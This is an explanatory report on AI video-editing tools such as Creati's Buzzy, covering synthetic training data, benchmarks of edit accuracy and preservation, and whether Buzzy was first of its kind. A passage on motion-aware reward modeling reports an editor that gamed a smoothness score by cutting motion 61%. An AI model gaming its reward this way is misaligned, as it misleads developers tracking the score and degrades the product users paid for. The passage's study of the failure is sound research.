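An editor that outputs video 720 pixels on the long side, like the one from Chen and colleagues, also has to enlarge the new jacket before pasting it into a phone video 1,920 pixels wide. The enlarged jacket will look softer than the man's face.

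Changing noon light to sunset alters the whole frame, so none of the original footage can be put back. The result depends entirely on how well the network redraws it.

### Before-and-after videos that nobody filmed

To learn all this, a network needs examples that each contain an original clip, a request, and the clip as it should look afterwards. Hardly any exist, because a crew would have to film the man twice, in two jackets, with every step and passing cloud the same. Instead of filming, researchers use other AI tools to make one of the two clips.

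Chen and colleagues made more than 1.2 million records this way. Of these, 400,000 add an object, 400,000 remove one, and over 400,000 replace an object or change a property such as its colour. For each removal, one tool finds the object, another masks it in every frame, and a third fills the hole with invented background. The same pair of videos in reverse order trains the network to add the object.

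In the red jacket example, the pipeline recolours the jacket in the first frame with an image editor, Qwen-Image-Edit. A video model, Wan-Animate, then applies the change to the rest of the clip. Because these tools don't always do what the request asked for, a language-and-vision model compares the original and edited clips and rewrites the request to fit what actually changed. Automatic checks then remove pairs with flicker, blur, bad edges or changes in the wrong place. The 1.2 million are records, not separate videos, since one pair can appear in both directions and with several wordings.

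The network learns to produce the "after" clip, so it matters whether that clip is real or artificial. In a record that adds an object, the "after" clip is real footage. If the record removes an object instead, the "after" clip has a background generated by the filling tool, and the network learns to imitate that tool, including its faults. Cong and colleagues mostly use the artificial clip as "before" and the real one as "after". They reverse the order only when a checking model finds no faults in the artificial clip.

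In Chen and colleagues' recoloring records, the "after" clip is artificial. If Wan-Animate shifted the wall slightly and the checks missed it, training would push the editor to shift walls slightly too. This may partly explain why editors make small changes outside the area of the request, though Chen and colleagues did not test this.

Their selection of clips may have a similar effect. They dropped footage in which the object was very small, ambiguous or mostly hidden, because their tools could not make good pairs from it. Shots like a hand half covering a bottle on a crowded shelf are ordinary in product videos, but a model trained on these records has had few such examples to learn from.

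#### Ditto's million edits

Bai and colleagues made their examples on a larger budget. They began with over 200,000 videos from Pexels, a stock footage site, and removed near-duplicates and clips with little movement. A language-and-vision model wrote a description of each remaining clip and a request for a suitable edit. An image editor applied that edit to one frame. Another tool estimated depth, the distance from the camera to each point, in every frame. A video generator then produced the new clip from the edited frame, the depth video and the request. Finally, an automatic check rejected failed edits, and a second video model cleaned up small faults in the rest.

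Bai and colleagues produced about a million edited videos, each 101 frames long at 1280 by 720 pixels. This took over 12,000 GPU-days, or about 17 minutes on one graphics processor for every edit they kept. They limited the total by using a faster, simplified version of the generator, which cut the computation needed for generation to a fifth.

A depth video records shapes and movement but no colour or texture, so a wall that isn't in the edited frame comes out with the right shape but a surface the generator made up. This suits changes of style, where every surface should change anyway, and about 700,000 of the edits are of that global type. Only about 300,000 add, remove or replace an object. Changing one jacket and leaving everything else alone requires a model trained mainly on the smaller group, or on other data. Chen and colleagues mixed Ditto's examples with their own.

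Bai and colleagues also had to train their editor to work without an edited frame, since a customer who gives only a written request can't supply one. Early in training, they gave the editor both the frame and the request. They then supplied the frame less and less often, and eventually not at all. Without this gradual change, the editor often missed part of what a request meant.

#### Getting more out of scarce pairs

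Still pictures are much easier to edit in bulk than videos, and a network can treat a picture as a one-frame video. Cong and colleagues added 5.4 million image pairs to their 1.5 million video pairs. Their editor learned kinds of edits that were not in the video pairs, such as changing the style of a whole scene.

Cong and colleagues also changed how training counts errors. If the jacket fills 5% of the frame, it accounts for only about 5% of the squared error, so a network that ignores the request and reproduces the original would score quite well. They therefore give extra weight to errors inside the mask. As an illustration, counting each error on the jacket ten times would raise its share from 5% to about 34%. The mask is needed only in training, so the user doesn't have to draw one.

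Liao and colleagues started training their network without any edited videos. They cut two clips from different moments of the same scene and had a language model describe the difference as if it were a request. For example, a man might be standing by a car in one clip and gone in the next. The network learned from this real footage that a place and its people stay the same while something in the scene changes. After training on about a million such clips, it needed fewer than 150,000 artificial pairs to learn exact edits.

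Most of these collections have one change per request, while a customer may well ask for several at once. Creati's sample requests include a new background and a logo in the corner. Long, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *CoinVE-200K* that editors trained on single changes tend to ignore part of a request for several, or to alter the wrong areas. Each of their 200,000 pairs combines two to five changes. If a tool hasn't been trained on such combinations, asking for one edit at a time may be safer, although each extra pass redraws the video.

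### What human feedback could add

Creati says it trained a small model with human feedback to understand edit requests. It has not published the model's size, how many people gave feedback, or what they judged. The claim is plausible because systems commonly put a small model in front of a large one. *Wan*, for example, describes a language model that expands short prompts into long descriptions like those used to train the video model.

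In an editor, such a model could turn "make the jacket pop" into "change the man's blue jacket to bright red; keep his face, the wall and the lighting". It could also work out which of two jackets the user means, or pick a suitable model for the job. Human feedback helps because "pop" has no single correct interpretation to learn from, and people can say which of two attempts is closer to what they wanted more easily than they can write down the ideal one.

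The usual way to use such choices is to train a reward model, which gives each attempt a score. If attempts A and B score a and b, the standard formula for the chance that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Equal scores give each attempt a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring attempt about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the formula matches the choices people made. The developer can then train the small model to produce attempts with higher scores.

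*Crayotter* (2026) applies a related method to a 9-billion-parameter model that assembles footage on a timeline. For each request, the training software ranks several finished videos made from the same material. It then divides the credit or blame for each video's rank among the stretches of editing decisions that led to it. A model that interprets requests could learn the same way, from people's opinions of the edited clip rather than of the reworded request.

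Feedback can also train the video model itself. Cong and colleagues had their editor make several versions of each edit, scored them all, and adjusted the network towards those that scored above the group's average. The score combined how much better the result matched a description of the edited video than a description of the original, how similar it was to the original video, and an estimate of how much people would like it. That estimate came from PickScore, an existing model of people's preferences among images, so human judgement was included only indirectly. For requests to add an object, this training raised the score for preserving the original from 8.3 to 9.8 out of 10. It made almost no difference for requests to replace an object, which is the kind of edit Creati's shoppable video example needs.

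A badly chosen score can make an editor worse. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, took edited videos and made copies with less movement, some by repeating frames and one by freezing the picture. They then applied a typical combined score, which rewards smoothness from frame to frame. A frozen video is perfectly smooth by this measure, and in 97% of cases the score ranked one of the damaged copies above the original edit. People preferred the original edit even to the mildest slowdown in 96% of votes.

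When the researchers trained an editor to raise that score, movement in its videos fell by 61%, while the match with the written request improved. A company tracking only the score and the match would think its product was getting better. In a shoppable video, the influencer would gesture less, and those gestures are a large part of what the business paid for.

Li, Gao and colleagues fixed the problem by giving the reward model the differences between successive frames as an extra input. They also trained it to reject slowed-down copies and copies with fake jitter, so that it would not simply reward more movement. In the same test, the reward model never gave a damaged copy the higher score. When they used it to train an editor, movement stayed close to its starting level.

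A good judge also has to look at the original clip. *VEFX-Bench* (2026) notes that earlier reward models did not explicitly compare the original video with the edited one, and introduces a model that takes both videos and the request as input. Without the original, neither a person nor a model can tell that an edit slightly changed the shade of a white wall. If Creati's raters saw only the finished clips, their feedback could have taught the small model what people find attractive, but very little about leaving the rest of the video unchanged.

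## How well do these editors leave the rest of a video alone?

Suppose a shop owner asks an editor to replace the bottle in an influencer's hand with a newer model. The editor may leave the old bottle in place, or make the new one hover slightly above her fingers. It may also get the bottle right but remove one of her earrings and turn the sign behind her into gibberish. A useful test therefore has to check whether the editor carried out the request, whether the result looks real, and whether everything else stayed the same.

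Creati's phrase "precisely at the pixel level" is mainly a claim that the rest of the video stays the same. Software that returned the file untouched would get a perfect score for preservation, so that score means little without one for how well the software carries out requests.

Several research groups have tested editors of this kind since 2025. None of the tests below covers Buzzy itself or Seedance 2.0 and Kling, which Filmora lists as the models behind Buzzy's video generator. The tests show what comparable editors can do, but Buzzy could be better or worse.

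### What earlier tests measured

Early tests detected flicker better than unwanted changes. *IVEBench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined many of the usual measures and tested eight editors on 600 videos. On the shorter clips, every editor scored at least 0.85 out of 1 for keeping a subject's appearance steady from frame to frame, but none scored above 0.49 for following instructions.

A subject can look the same throughout an edited clip without matching the original video. If an editor gives the influencer a different face and keeps it for the whole clip, the frames still match each other very well.

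Chen, Zhang and colleagues also had a language-and-vision model rate each editor from 1 to 5 on how well it carried out requests and how well it kept the content that should not change. VACE, a general tool for making and editing video, scored only 2.16 for carrying out requests but 4.03 for keeping content, partly because it changed so little. StableV2V scored 3.56 for carrying out requests but only 1.79 for keeping content.

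The judging model received the edited video, the request and a written description of the original, but never the original video.

### Three edits in one request

*CoVEBench* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives its judge both the original and the edited video. It has 416 clips of 3 to 21 seconds and 626 requests, each combining about three edits, and it breaks the requests down into 9,990 checklist questions. Language models drafted the requests and the questions, and human annotators checked the questions and kept about two thirds of them.

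In one request, the video shows a machine pouring espresso into a glass. The editor has to turn the black background into a white wall, add a glass on each side, fill both with espresso and leave everything else alone. Ten questions cover the edits, including whether there are exactly three cups, whether any of them hang in mid-air, and whether the middle cup fills up without overflowing. Three more are answered with a score out of 10 for how well the editor preserved the streams of coffee, the camera framing and the machine's metallic surface.

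These are the results for seven of the ten editors. The first two are commercial, and anyone can download the others. Ditto here means the editor that Bai and colleagues trained on their million artificial edits.

| Editor | Followed the request (%) | Looked real (%) | Both (%) | Preserved the rest (out of 100) | Pixel similarity (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.7 | 82.0 | 80.0 | 56.9 | 87.9 | 0.48 |
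| HappyHorse 1.0 | 76.5 | 84.5 | 55.2 | 92.7 | 0.51 |
| OmniWeaving | 57.2 | 61.8 | 30.1 | 85.1 | 0.46 |
| Kiwi-Edit | 53.9 | 56.1 | 29.0 | 79.5 | 0.61 |
| Ditto | 49.5 | 60.7 | 26.5 | 58.0 | 0.36 |
| Lucy Edit | 50.9 | 58.7 | 26.0 | 86.1 | 0.76 |
| VACE | 22.9 | 41.4 | 9.7 | 81.7 | 0.71 |

The scores in the "both" column are much lower than those in the two columns before it, which average over single questions. An edit counts in the "both" column only if the answer to every question about it is right, so one hovering cup fails the whole group of added cups.

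Even this column overstates how well the editors would serve the customer, because it counts single edits and the customer asked for three. If Wan2.7 succeeded at each edit independently 56.9% of the time, it would get all three right in about 18% of requests (0.569³). Failures probably cluster on difficult clips, which would raise that share, but it can't be much above 57%.

#### How far to trust the judge

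The judge was a vision-language model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Wu and colleagues had people answer the same questions about 100 edited videos, and the model's answers matched more than 93% of the time. The model and the people also ranked the editors in the same order.

That is good agreement for single questions, but errors add up under the strict score because an edit must pass every question. The edit that adds a group of cups has four questions. If the judge were wrong on 7% of questions at random, it would pass a flawless version of that edit only 75% of the time (0.93⁴). It would also pass some bad edits by mistake, but fewer, since one wrong answer rarely saves an edit with several faults. The real success rates could therefore be noticeably higher than the table suggests, but the order of the editors should hold.

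Three of the ten authors work for Kuaishou on its Kling model, which gave them a commercial reason to be hard on rival models. The team didn't test Kling. But the two commercial rivals did far better than everything else tested, and the team has published the videos and questions for others to check.

#### What the preservation scores measure

Wan2.7's 87.9 and HappyHorse 1.0's 92.7 are averages of the judge's scores out of 10, multiplied by ten. The judge gets the request and both videos, so it should not penalize changes that the user asked for. It checks whether the espresso machine still looks like the same machine, so a video whose wall has turned very slightly pinker could well get full marks.

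An average also doesn't show how the damage is spread. HappyHorse 1.0 could have scored about 9.3 on nearly every question, or 10 on nine out of ten questions and 2.7 on the rest. A marketer would much prefer the second pattern, because most clips would be clean and another attempt might fix the others, whereas in the first nearly every clip would be slightly flawed.

Pixel similarity sounds closer to what Creati promised. Wu and colleagues used a standard measure called SSIM (structural similarity), on ten greyscale frames from each video. Leaving out two small constants, the formula for comparing an original frame x with an edited frame y is

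SSIM = [2·μx·μy / (μx² + μy²)] × [2·σxy / (σx² + σy²)]

The μ terms are each frame's average brightness, and σx² and σy² measure how much its brightness varies. The covariance, σxy, measures whether light and dark areas fall in the same places in both frames. Two identical frames score 1.

Suppose the user asks for a small camera move across a patterned wall. Brightness and contrast stay the same, with both variances at 100, but the pattern no longer lines up with the original, so the covariance drops from 100 to 50. The score falls to 2 × 50 / 200 = 0.5, even though the editor did what the user asked and left the wall undamaged.

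Wu and colleagues left background changes, including new lighting and weather, out of this measure, so those can't explain the low scores. They describe no such exclusion for camera moves, new visual styles or subjects that change position. Some of the lost similarity must therefore come from those requests and some from damage. The measure doesn't separate the two, so a score near 0.5 doesn't mean that an editor ruined half the picture.

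They also compared only the objects that should have stayed the same, this time leaving out camera moves and restyled videos. Wan2.7 scored 0.815 and HappyHorse 1.0 scored 0.823, where 1 is a perfect match. But this measure compares a neural network's numerical summaries of the objects, so it too can miss small pixel differences.

Neither measure settles the claim about pixel-level precision. That would require comparing the pixels outside the edited area before and after the edit, using clips in which the camera and lighting were supposed to stay the same.

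### Does better editing mean worse preservation?

Wu and colleagues report a clear trade-off between carrying out edits and preserving the rest of the video. In their example, Ditto follows requests about as well as Lucy Edit but scores 58.0 for preservation, against Lucy Edit's 86.1. This is likely because most of Ditto's training examples restyle the whole picture.

Wan2.7 and HappyHorse 1.0 show a milder version. Wan2.7 follows more of the requests and HappyHorse 1.0 preserves more of the original.

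The trade-off is weaker across the whole table, though. OmniWeaving completes the most edits of any open editor and has the second-best preservation score among them. The two commercial editors beat every open one on both measures. An editor with fixed abilities may have to sacrifice some preservation to complete more edits, but a better editor can improve on both. Preservation alone is of little use when an editor completes few of the requested edits, as with VACE.

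The kind of edit also matters. For each kind, these are the highest shares of edits that any open editor got completely right:

| Kind of edit | Best open editor | Completely right |
|---|---|---|
| New visual style | OmniWeaving | 88% |
| New background or lighting | OmniWeaving | 80% |
| Remove a person or object | ICVE | 59% |
| Replace a person or object | ReCo | 52% |
| Change the camera | ICVE | 23% |

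Replacing a product, Creati's main example for businesses, is near the bottom. Wu and colleagues found that camera, motion and subject edits were harder for the commercial editors too. They also noticed that these editors often blended new objects in badly, so the objects looked like stickers on the footage.

Product replacement is harder in practice than in *CoVEBench*, which gives editors only a written request. Any believable bottle will satisfy that request, but a business needs its own bottle with its own label. *Kiwi-Edit* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that is closer to the real job. In 70 of its 110 cases, the editor receives a picture of a particular object and has to put that object into the video. The judge caps the scores for movement and shadows at the score for the object's identity, so an editor gets no credit for a steady, well-lit bottle of the wrong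 brand.

The requests in *CoVEBench* also leave out sound. Its results say nothing about Creati's suggestion that a user can change the presenter's script.

### Scores for single edits

*OpenVE-3M* (He, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduced another test, OpenVE-Bench, which has 431 clips and covers eight kinds of edit. A vision-language model scores each result from 1 to 5 on following the instruction, consistency with the original, and visual quality. The consistency and quality scores can't be higher than the score for following the instruction.

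This rule stops an editor from earning a high consistency score by doing nothing. Such an editor gets 1 for following the instruction, so its perfect preservation also counts as 1. The rule doesn't penalize an editor that follows the instruction but also changes things it should have left alone. An edit that scores 5 for the instruction, 2 for consistency and 5 for quality still averages 4.0, so an editor with a good overall score can still make serious unwanted changes to some clips.

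The newest results come from *VINCIE-NExT* (2026), which researchers at ByteDance and two universities published in October. Their editor first changes a single frame, then uses the original and edited versions of that frame to guide the edit of the whole video. The table compares it with Kiwi-Edit and Aleph, a commercial editor from the American company Runway. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged all three.

| Kind of edit | Runway Aleph | Kiwi-Edit | VINCIE-NExT |
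|---|---|---|---|
| New visual style | 3.72 | 3.72 | 4.17 |
| New background | 2.62 | 2.67 | 2.55 |
| Change an object | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.48 |
| Remove an object | 4.16 | 2.69 | 3.24 |
| Add an object | 2.78 | 2.55 | 2.27 |
| **Average of these five** | **3.49** | **3.11** | **3.14** |
| Subtitles | 3.62 | – | 3.45 |
| Creative changes | 3.64 | – | 3.41 |
| Camera | 4.53 | – | 2.06 |
| **Average of all eight** | **3.65** | – | **3.08** |

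Lin and colleagues reported scores for only five of the eight kinds of edit, so their overall 3.11 isn't directly comparable with VINCIE-NExT's 3.08, which covers all eight. On the five kinds that both teams reported, VINCIE-NExT averages 3.14, practically the same as Lin and colleagues' score.

Kiwi-Edit scored 2.67 for new backgrounds, slightly above Aleph's 2.62, but the gap is too small to show that it does the job better. Because of the cost, He and colleagues tested Aleph on only 30 clips of each kind. If scores typically vary by about one point from clip to clip, chance alone would move an average of 30 clips by about 0.18, more than three times the 0.05 gap between the two editors.

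Small score differences can still be real when both editors work on every clip. *VINCIE-NExT* compares two versions of the editor that scored only 0.08 points apart overall. Ten people compared the two versions' results on all 431 clips. For consistency, they preferred the higher-scoring version 28% of the time and the other version 9% of the time.

New backgrounds were among the easiest edits for open editors in *CoVEBench*, but they are Aleph's worst in OpenVE-Bench. The likely reason is that OpenVE-Bench's score includes how well the people in front of the background are preserved, while the completion rate in *CoVEBench* covers only the edit. In examples from He and colleagues, Lucy Edit was asked for a new background and also changed the dog in front of it, while ICVE, given the same kind of request, erased a woman and altered a man's appearance. Creati's sample request for a "more high-tech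 feel" behind the presenter carries the same risk.

Aleph, a commercial product, scored 4.53 for camera edits, while VINCIE-NExT, a research editor, scored 2.06. These edits switch between close-ups, medium shots and wide shots, so the editor has to redraw the scene from a new distance. Because commercial products can be this far ahead, results for open editors are a poor guide to what Buzzy can do if it uses a strong commercial model.

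The commercial side of the comparison is also becoming outdated. Aleph dates from 2025, and *VINCIE-NExT* reports the same scores for it as He and colleagues do.

### One edit after another

Refining a clip step by step, as Creati recommends, can damage parts that were already right, because a typical editor redraws the whole picture with each edit.

Suppose a white wall has a brightness of 240 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and every edit shifts it by 2 levels without anyone asking. If the shifts go up and down at random, they partly cancel out, and the typical error after n edits is 2 × √n. That is 6 levels after nine edits, which few viewers would notice. If the editor always darkens the wall, the errors add up to 2 × n. After nine edits the wall is 18 levels darker and looks greyish next to the original.

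The same applies to faces and labels, where viewers notice damage more easily, though it is harder to measure. If one edit slightly blurs a letter, the next edit copies the blurred version and may turn it into a different letter.

Wu and colleagues measured the effect by giving editors the same combined requests in two ways, all at once and one edit at a time:

| | All at once | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
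| Followed the request | 56.6% | 48.7% |
| Looked real | 56.5% | 51.6% |
| Both | 30.6% | 23.7% |

They found that later edits often overwrote earlier ones, and that faults grew as each edit started from an already damaged video. They do not say which editor or editors produced these figures, but the scores for making all the edits at once are close to those of the best open editors.

Wu and colleagues found that accuracy falls as a request gets longer, but splitting up the request lowered it even more in their test. This result is somewhat surprising, because the findings of Long and colleagues seemed to favour asking for one thing at a time. It suggests that a user with three changes in mind should probably try asking for all three at once first.

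Software could avoid some of this damage by keeping a list of the user's requests and applying the whole list to the original file each time, instead of editing the latest version. Compositing after each edit would also help. VINCIE-NExT avoids one source of error by passing its edited frame to the next stage in compressed form, which skips a round of decoding and encoding.

Creati's idea of making ten versions of one advertisement is less risky in this respect, as long as the user makes each version from the original and not from an earlier version. Each version then goes through the editor only once.

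### What is known about Buzzy itself

There appears to be no published evaluation of Buzzy's editing. With the April release, Creati offered journalists a press kit of product demos, short animations and screenshots. Those can show that an edit is possible but not how many attempts it took, and a company picks its own best examples.

Filmora's review of Buzzy didn't measure how well it preserves the rest of a video. The reviewer called changing a jacket's colour without regenerating the clip a real time-saver, but added "when it works" and gave no success rate. The reviewer also said that users can highlight an area as well as type a request. If that is right, Buzzy may have the outline it would need to restore the original pixels everywhere else. The highlight could equally be used only to guide the model towards the area to edit.

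User comments are brief and mixed. On Product Hunt, one person noticed that characters' clothing stayed the same from shot to shot, which most tools get wrong. Another was happy overall but wrote that complex scenes "can still have some small details that need fixing". Neither comment compares an edited clip with its original.

After the July relaunch, a Product Hunt user reported a 14-second limit on uploads. That is just under the 15-second maximum for clips from Seedance 2.0, which would make sense if Buzzy passes its edits to a model of that kind. A 30-second advertisement would need three uploads. The editor would draw the new bottle three times, and the label could look slightly different in each part.

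Filmora reported in June that Buzzy exports video at 1080p at most, even on the most expensive plan. That is enough for most social media, but a business that films in 4K would lose detail across the whole picture, including the parts it didn't ask Buzzy to change. Buzzy's model could also work at a lower resolution and enlarge the result to 1080p. Most of the open editors would have to do this, since they ran at 480p to 720p in these tests. Creati may have changed the export limit or the model's working resolution since the summer.

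A customer could test the pixel claim fairly easily. They would film a clip on a tripod in steady light and ask Buzzy to recolour one object. Ordinary editing software can then subtract the original from the edited video, frame by frame, which leaves black wherever the two match. Video compression adds faint noise, which the customer can estimate by exporting the original again at the same size and quality and subtracting the original from that copy. If the area around the object is no brighter than this noise, Buzzy has not changed it. If outlines of the face and furniture show up, the model has redrawn them.

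## Was Buzzy the first product of its kind?

Buzzy was not the first product to change the contents of a video from a typed request. Five others offered this between June and December 2025, and at least one of them appears to have taken requests in a chat. Creati has published no evidence that Buzzy was the first to make these edits precisely or the first to make them easy for a shop owner, though it could still argue either.

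In its release, Creati described the "AI Video Photoshop" as a new category "that allows users to modify any video simply by chatting". Other products' release dates can show whether Buzzy was the first to offer the two features in that description: editing by chat and changing what is inside existing footage. The comparison with Photoshop also implies that everything else in the video stays identical. Buzzy may well have been the first product marketed as an "AI Video Photoshop", but that would not show that its features were new.

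### Changing existing footage

Research on this kind of editing began years before the launch. According to Lin and colleagues, the 2023 project InsV2V pioneered training an AI editor on artificial before-and-after videos. In October 2024, Meta (2024) presented Movie Gen, a set of research models that could add, remove or replace things in a video from a text prompt.

Products followed in the summer of 2025. The table is based on the makers' own pages (Luma AI's *Introducing Modify Video*, 2025; Runway, 2025; Decart's *Lucy Edit Dev*, 2025; Kuaishou, 2025) and on PetaPixel's report about Adobe.

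| Release | Product | What the user supplies | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June 2025 | Luma Modify Video | A clip of up to 10 seconds, with a prompt, a reference picture or a restyled first frame | Setting, lighting and style, or single items such as a shirt, a prop or the sky |
| 25 July 2025 | Runway Aleph | A clip of up to 5 seconds and a written request | Objects, lighting, style and camera angle |
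| 18 September 2025 | Decart Lucy Edit Dev | A clip and a written request, with no mask | Clothes, people, objects, colours and scenery |
| 1 December 2025 | Kling O1 | Text, pictures and video clips, for results of 3 to 10 seconds | Passers-by, time of day, clothes, people and style |
| 16 December 2025 | Adobe Firefly, Prompt to Edit | A generated clip and a written request | Objects, backgrounds, lighting and focal length |
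| 30 April 2026 | Buzzy | An existing clip and a request typed in a chat | Passers-by, eye contact, lighting, products and backgrounds |

These five earlier products ran on four editing models, because Adobe used Runway's Aleph. PetaPixel described Adobe's feature as a way to edit generated clips, so it may not have worked on filmed footage at first. Users can now upload a clip from their own device, according to Adobe's *AI video editor*. The other four products accepted existing video from the start.

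Kuaishou's announcement of Kling O1 came five months before Creati's and reads much like it. It describes a "conversational experience" with no manual masking, gives "remove passersby" as a sample request, and calls the repairs "pixel-level". In the April release, Creati presented "generate first, then refine" as a new way of working, but Tom's Guide's *Adobe Firefly adds AI video features most generators lack* had already used those four words to describe Adobe's approach.

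Luma AI also described a use close to Creati's influencer example. When it released Ray3 Modify, a newer editing model, in December 2025, it told brands they could work with actors to promote products and keep the result in line with the original performance. Creati's wording in April was "preserving the influencer's original performance".

AI video companies often claim to be first, and many define the category narrowly enough for the claim to hold. Kuaishou called Kling O1 the industry's first "unified multimodal creation tool", and Decart called Lucy Edit the first open-source model of its kind. Creati's category is much broader, so it is easier to find earlier products that fit.

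Buzzy may have accepted longer videos than Luma or Aleph. A user reported a 14-second upload limit in July, compared with 10 seconds for Luma and 5 for Aleph. If the same limit applied in April, Buzzy could have edited a 14-second advertisement whole, while an Aleph customer would have had to cut it into three. That is a useful improvement, but the limit means Buzzy still couldn't edit "any video".

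### Editing in a conversation

A chat keeps the earlier messages, while a prompt box handles each request separately, though the two can look the same on screen. In a chat, a customer who has just asked for a red jacket can type "a bit darker" and expect the software to work out what should get darker. Kuaishou called Kling O1 "conversational", but its examples are all single prompts.

Runway let customers edit video through a back-and-forth chat. It launched Chat Mode on 12 June 2025 and opened Aleph to all paying customers on 31 July, according to its list of updates (Runway, 2026). Runway's *Creating with Chat Mode* explains how the two work together. A customer uploads a video, describes the change, and then says what to keep and what to change in the next attempt. The software processes the whole conversation again with each new message. *How to Transform Videos* tells customers to drag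 a clip into Chat Mode to edit it with Aleph.

Neither guide has a publication date, so Runway could have connected Chat Mode to Aleph later than July. But the Chat Mode guide has screenshots from December 2025, and the other guide gives the five-second limit of the first Aleph, which Runway replaced in May 2026. Runway therefore very probably offered video editing by chat some months before Buzzy did.

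Chat was one of several ways to use Runway, whereas Creati built the April version of Buzzy around chat. A beginner might well prefer a product with only a chat box. That would make Buzzy a useful, simpler version of something that already existed, but not a new category of product.

ChatCut, another startup, also offers video editing by chat, but it is for long interviews and people talking to the camera, according to TechNode Global. The user describes the result they want, and ChatCut assembles a draft cut in minutes. If a marketer gave it a two-hour interview, it could find the best ten minutes and put them in order, but it would not change the speaker's jacket or the wall behind them. Buzzy could change the jacket, but it had no timeline for cutting the interview. Because the two products do different kinds of editing, ChatCut is a poor counterexample to Creati's claim.

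### The best case for Creati

Creati's strongest argument is that the earlier tools changed too much of the video. Runway, which makes a leading editor, published a similar criticism three weeks after Buzzy's launch. Its *Introducing Aleph 2.0 and Edit Studio* (2026) says that most AI video editing models "change more than what you asked for", for example by adding cuts or altering objects. Runway had a reason to exaggerate, because it was selling an upgrade that was supposed to fix this, but it was still criticizing its own field.

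Decart makes a similar admission in its notes on Lucy Edit. It promises to preserve motion and composition "perfectly", but warns that changing the whole scene often changes the identity of the person in it, that colour changes can be too weak or too strong, and that added objects often stick to the subject. In Lin and colleagues' tests, Lucy Edit averaged 2.22 out of 5, well below Aleph.

If every rival damaged the rest of the picture and Buzzy did not, Creati could fairly call Buzzy the first tool to deserve the comparison with Photoshop. Proving it would require giving the same clips and requests to the versions of Buzzy, Aleph, Kling O1 and Luma's editor available on 30 April 2026, then comparing the areas that should not have changed. This is now hard because Runway has upgraded Aleph and Creati has relaunched Buzzy. The next best evidence would be edited clips that customers saved in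 the spring, together with the originals.

Buzzy also may not have been far ahead. On 7 April 2026 Runway began offering Seedance 2.0 for generating and editing video, at first only to customers outside the US on its Unlimited and Enterprise plans. If Buzzy used the same model for its edits, some of Runway's customers had it three weeks earlier. Any advantage in preserving the original footage would then have to come from Creati's own additions, such as clearer requests to the model or software that restores the original pixels.

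Creati could instead argue that the earlier tools were for professionals. Luma wrote that Modify Video was for "professional creatives" and suggested using it for pitch decks and final renders. The first Aleph was also awkward for a shop owner, because Runway limited files to 64 MB and the software automatically cropped any video that did not fit one of its supported aspect ratios.

But Kuaishou listed social media creators, advertisers and online shops among the intended users of Kling O1. Meta went further and turned Movie Gen into a free tool for the general public. It could transform up to ten seconds of video, according to CyberInsider's *Meta launches generative AI video editing across its platforms*. Beginners could therefore already alter a video without learning editing software, but at launch they had to choose from more than 50 preset changes, such as a new outfit or location,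 and could not yet type their own requests.

To show that Buzzy was the first of these tools that ordinary businesses could use, Creati would need to test it with them. It could ask shop owners with no editing experience to replace a product in the same clip, some with Buzzy and some with Runway or Kling, and count how many got a video they would publish. If many more succeeded with Buzzy, that would be good evidence of a real advance, even if both products used the same model. Creati Studio's user total is not a substitute for this test.

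Creati seems to have been early in making the product swap its main selling point to small businesses. On 21 May, Runway put "swap a product for a new variant or colorway" at the top of its list of uses and named small business owners among the intended customers. Three weeks is too short for Runway to have developed Aleph 2.0 in response to Buzzy, so both companies had probably noticed the same demand.

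### How the $20 million compares

Buzzy has raised a lot for a startup that builds on other companies' models, though much less than the companies that train those models.

| Company | Round | Amount | Main business |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatCut | Seed | $1.35 million | Cutting interviews by chat |
| Creatify | Series A, June 2025 | $15.5 million | Making and testing video advertisements |
| Creati | Spring 2026 | $20 million | Buzzy and Creati Studio |
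| Runway | Series E, February 2026 | $315 million | Training video models and selling tools |
| Luma AI | November 2025 | $900 million | Training video models and selling tools |

ChatCut's round, reported by TechNode Global, was an early one led by the Chinese firm ZhenFund, so it is weak evidence of what investors would pay for a company with Creati's history. Creatify, which also sells to marketers, is a closer match. Chowdhry (2025), in *Creatify*, puts its total funding at $23 million, compared with about $28 million in Creati's two documented rounds. Eighteen months after its launch, Creatify's ARR was lower than the figure Creati claimed for Creati Studio's first year. On these figures, Creati's $20 million looks normal for a company of its kind.

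Runway raised almost 16 times as much as Creati in a single round, and Luma raised 45 times as much, according to Dataconomy. They need the money to train world models, which Creati can largely avoid doing. These models are meant to simulate how a scene behaves as well as how it looks. In *New Funding to Scale World Simulation*, Valenzuela (2026) wrote that Runway would spend its new capital on training them. Bloomberg's *AI Video Startup Runway Valued at $5.3 Billion With New Funding* (2026) attributed the $5.3 billion valuation to a person familiar with the deal.

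Kuaishou funds Kling from a much larger business, so Kling has no comparable funding round. Kuaishou's *Kling AI Annualized Revenue Run Rate Hits USD240 Million in December 2025* puts Kling's annualized revenue at $240 million, up from $100 million nine months earlier. That is 16 times the $15 million that Creati claimed for Creati Studio.

Adobe Ventures, Adobe's investment arm, took part in Runway's round. Adobe therefore owns a share of a company that competes with Firefly for customers and whose model Adobe sells inside Firefly. A startup like Creati has to compete with both companies while probably renting its models from a third.

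### The competition in late 2026

Runway has since overtaken Buzzy on some limits that matter to advertisers. According to Runway's help pages, Edit Studio accepts clips of up to 30 seconds, at up to 1080p and with up to ten cuts. A standard 30-second advertisement fits in one upload, and Aleph 2.0 can apply a change across all the relevant shots. Customers can first approve the change as a still picture, so a business can check a product label, for example, before paying to edit the whole video. Adobe now also offers Aleph 2.0 in Firefly.

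Runway's customers may be able to get the result that Creati promised, without changing the original pixels. In July 2026 Runway added a tool that cuts out an object in a video when the user describes it in writing, and in August it added tools for layering videos. A customer could edit a clip, cut out the new bottle and lay it over the original footage. This takes much more work than typing one sentence, and it still has the usual problems of compositing.

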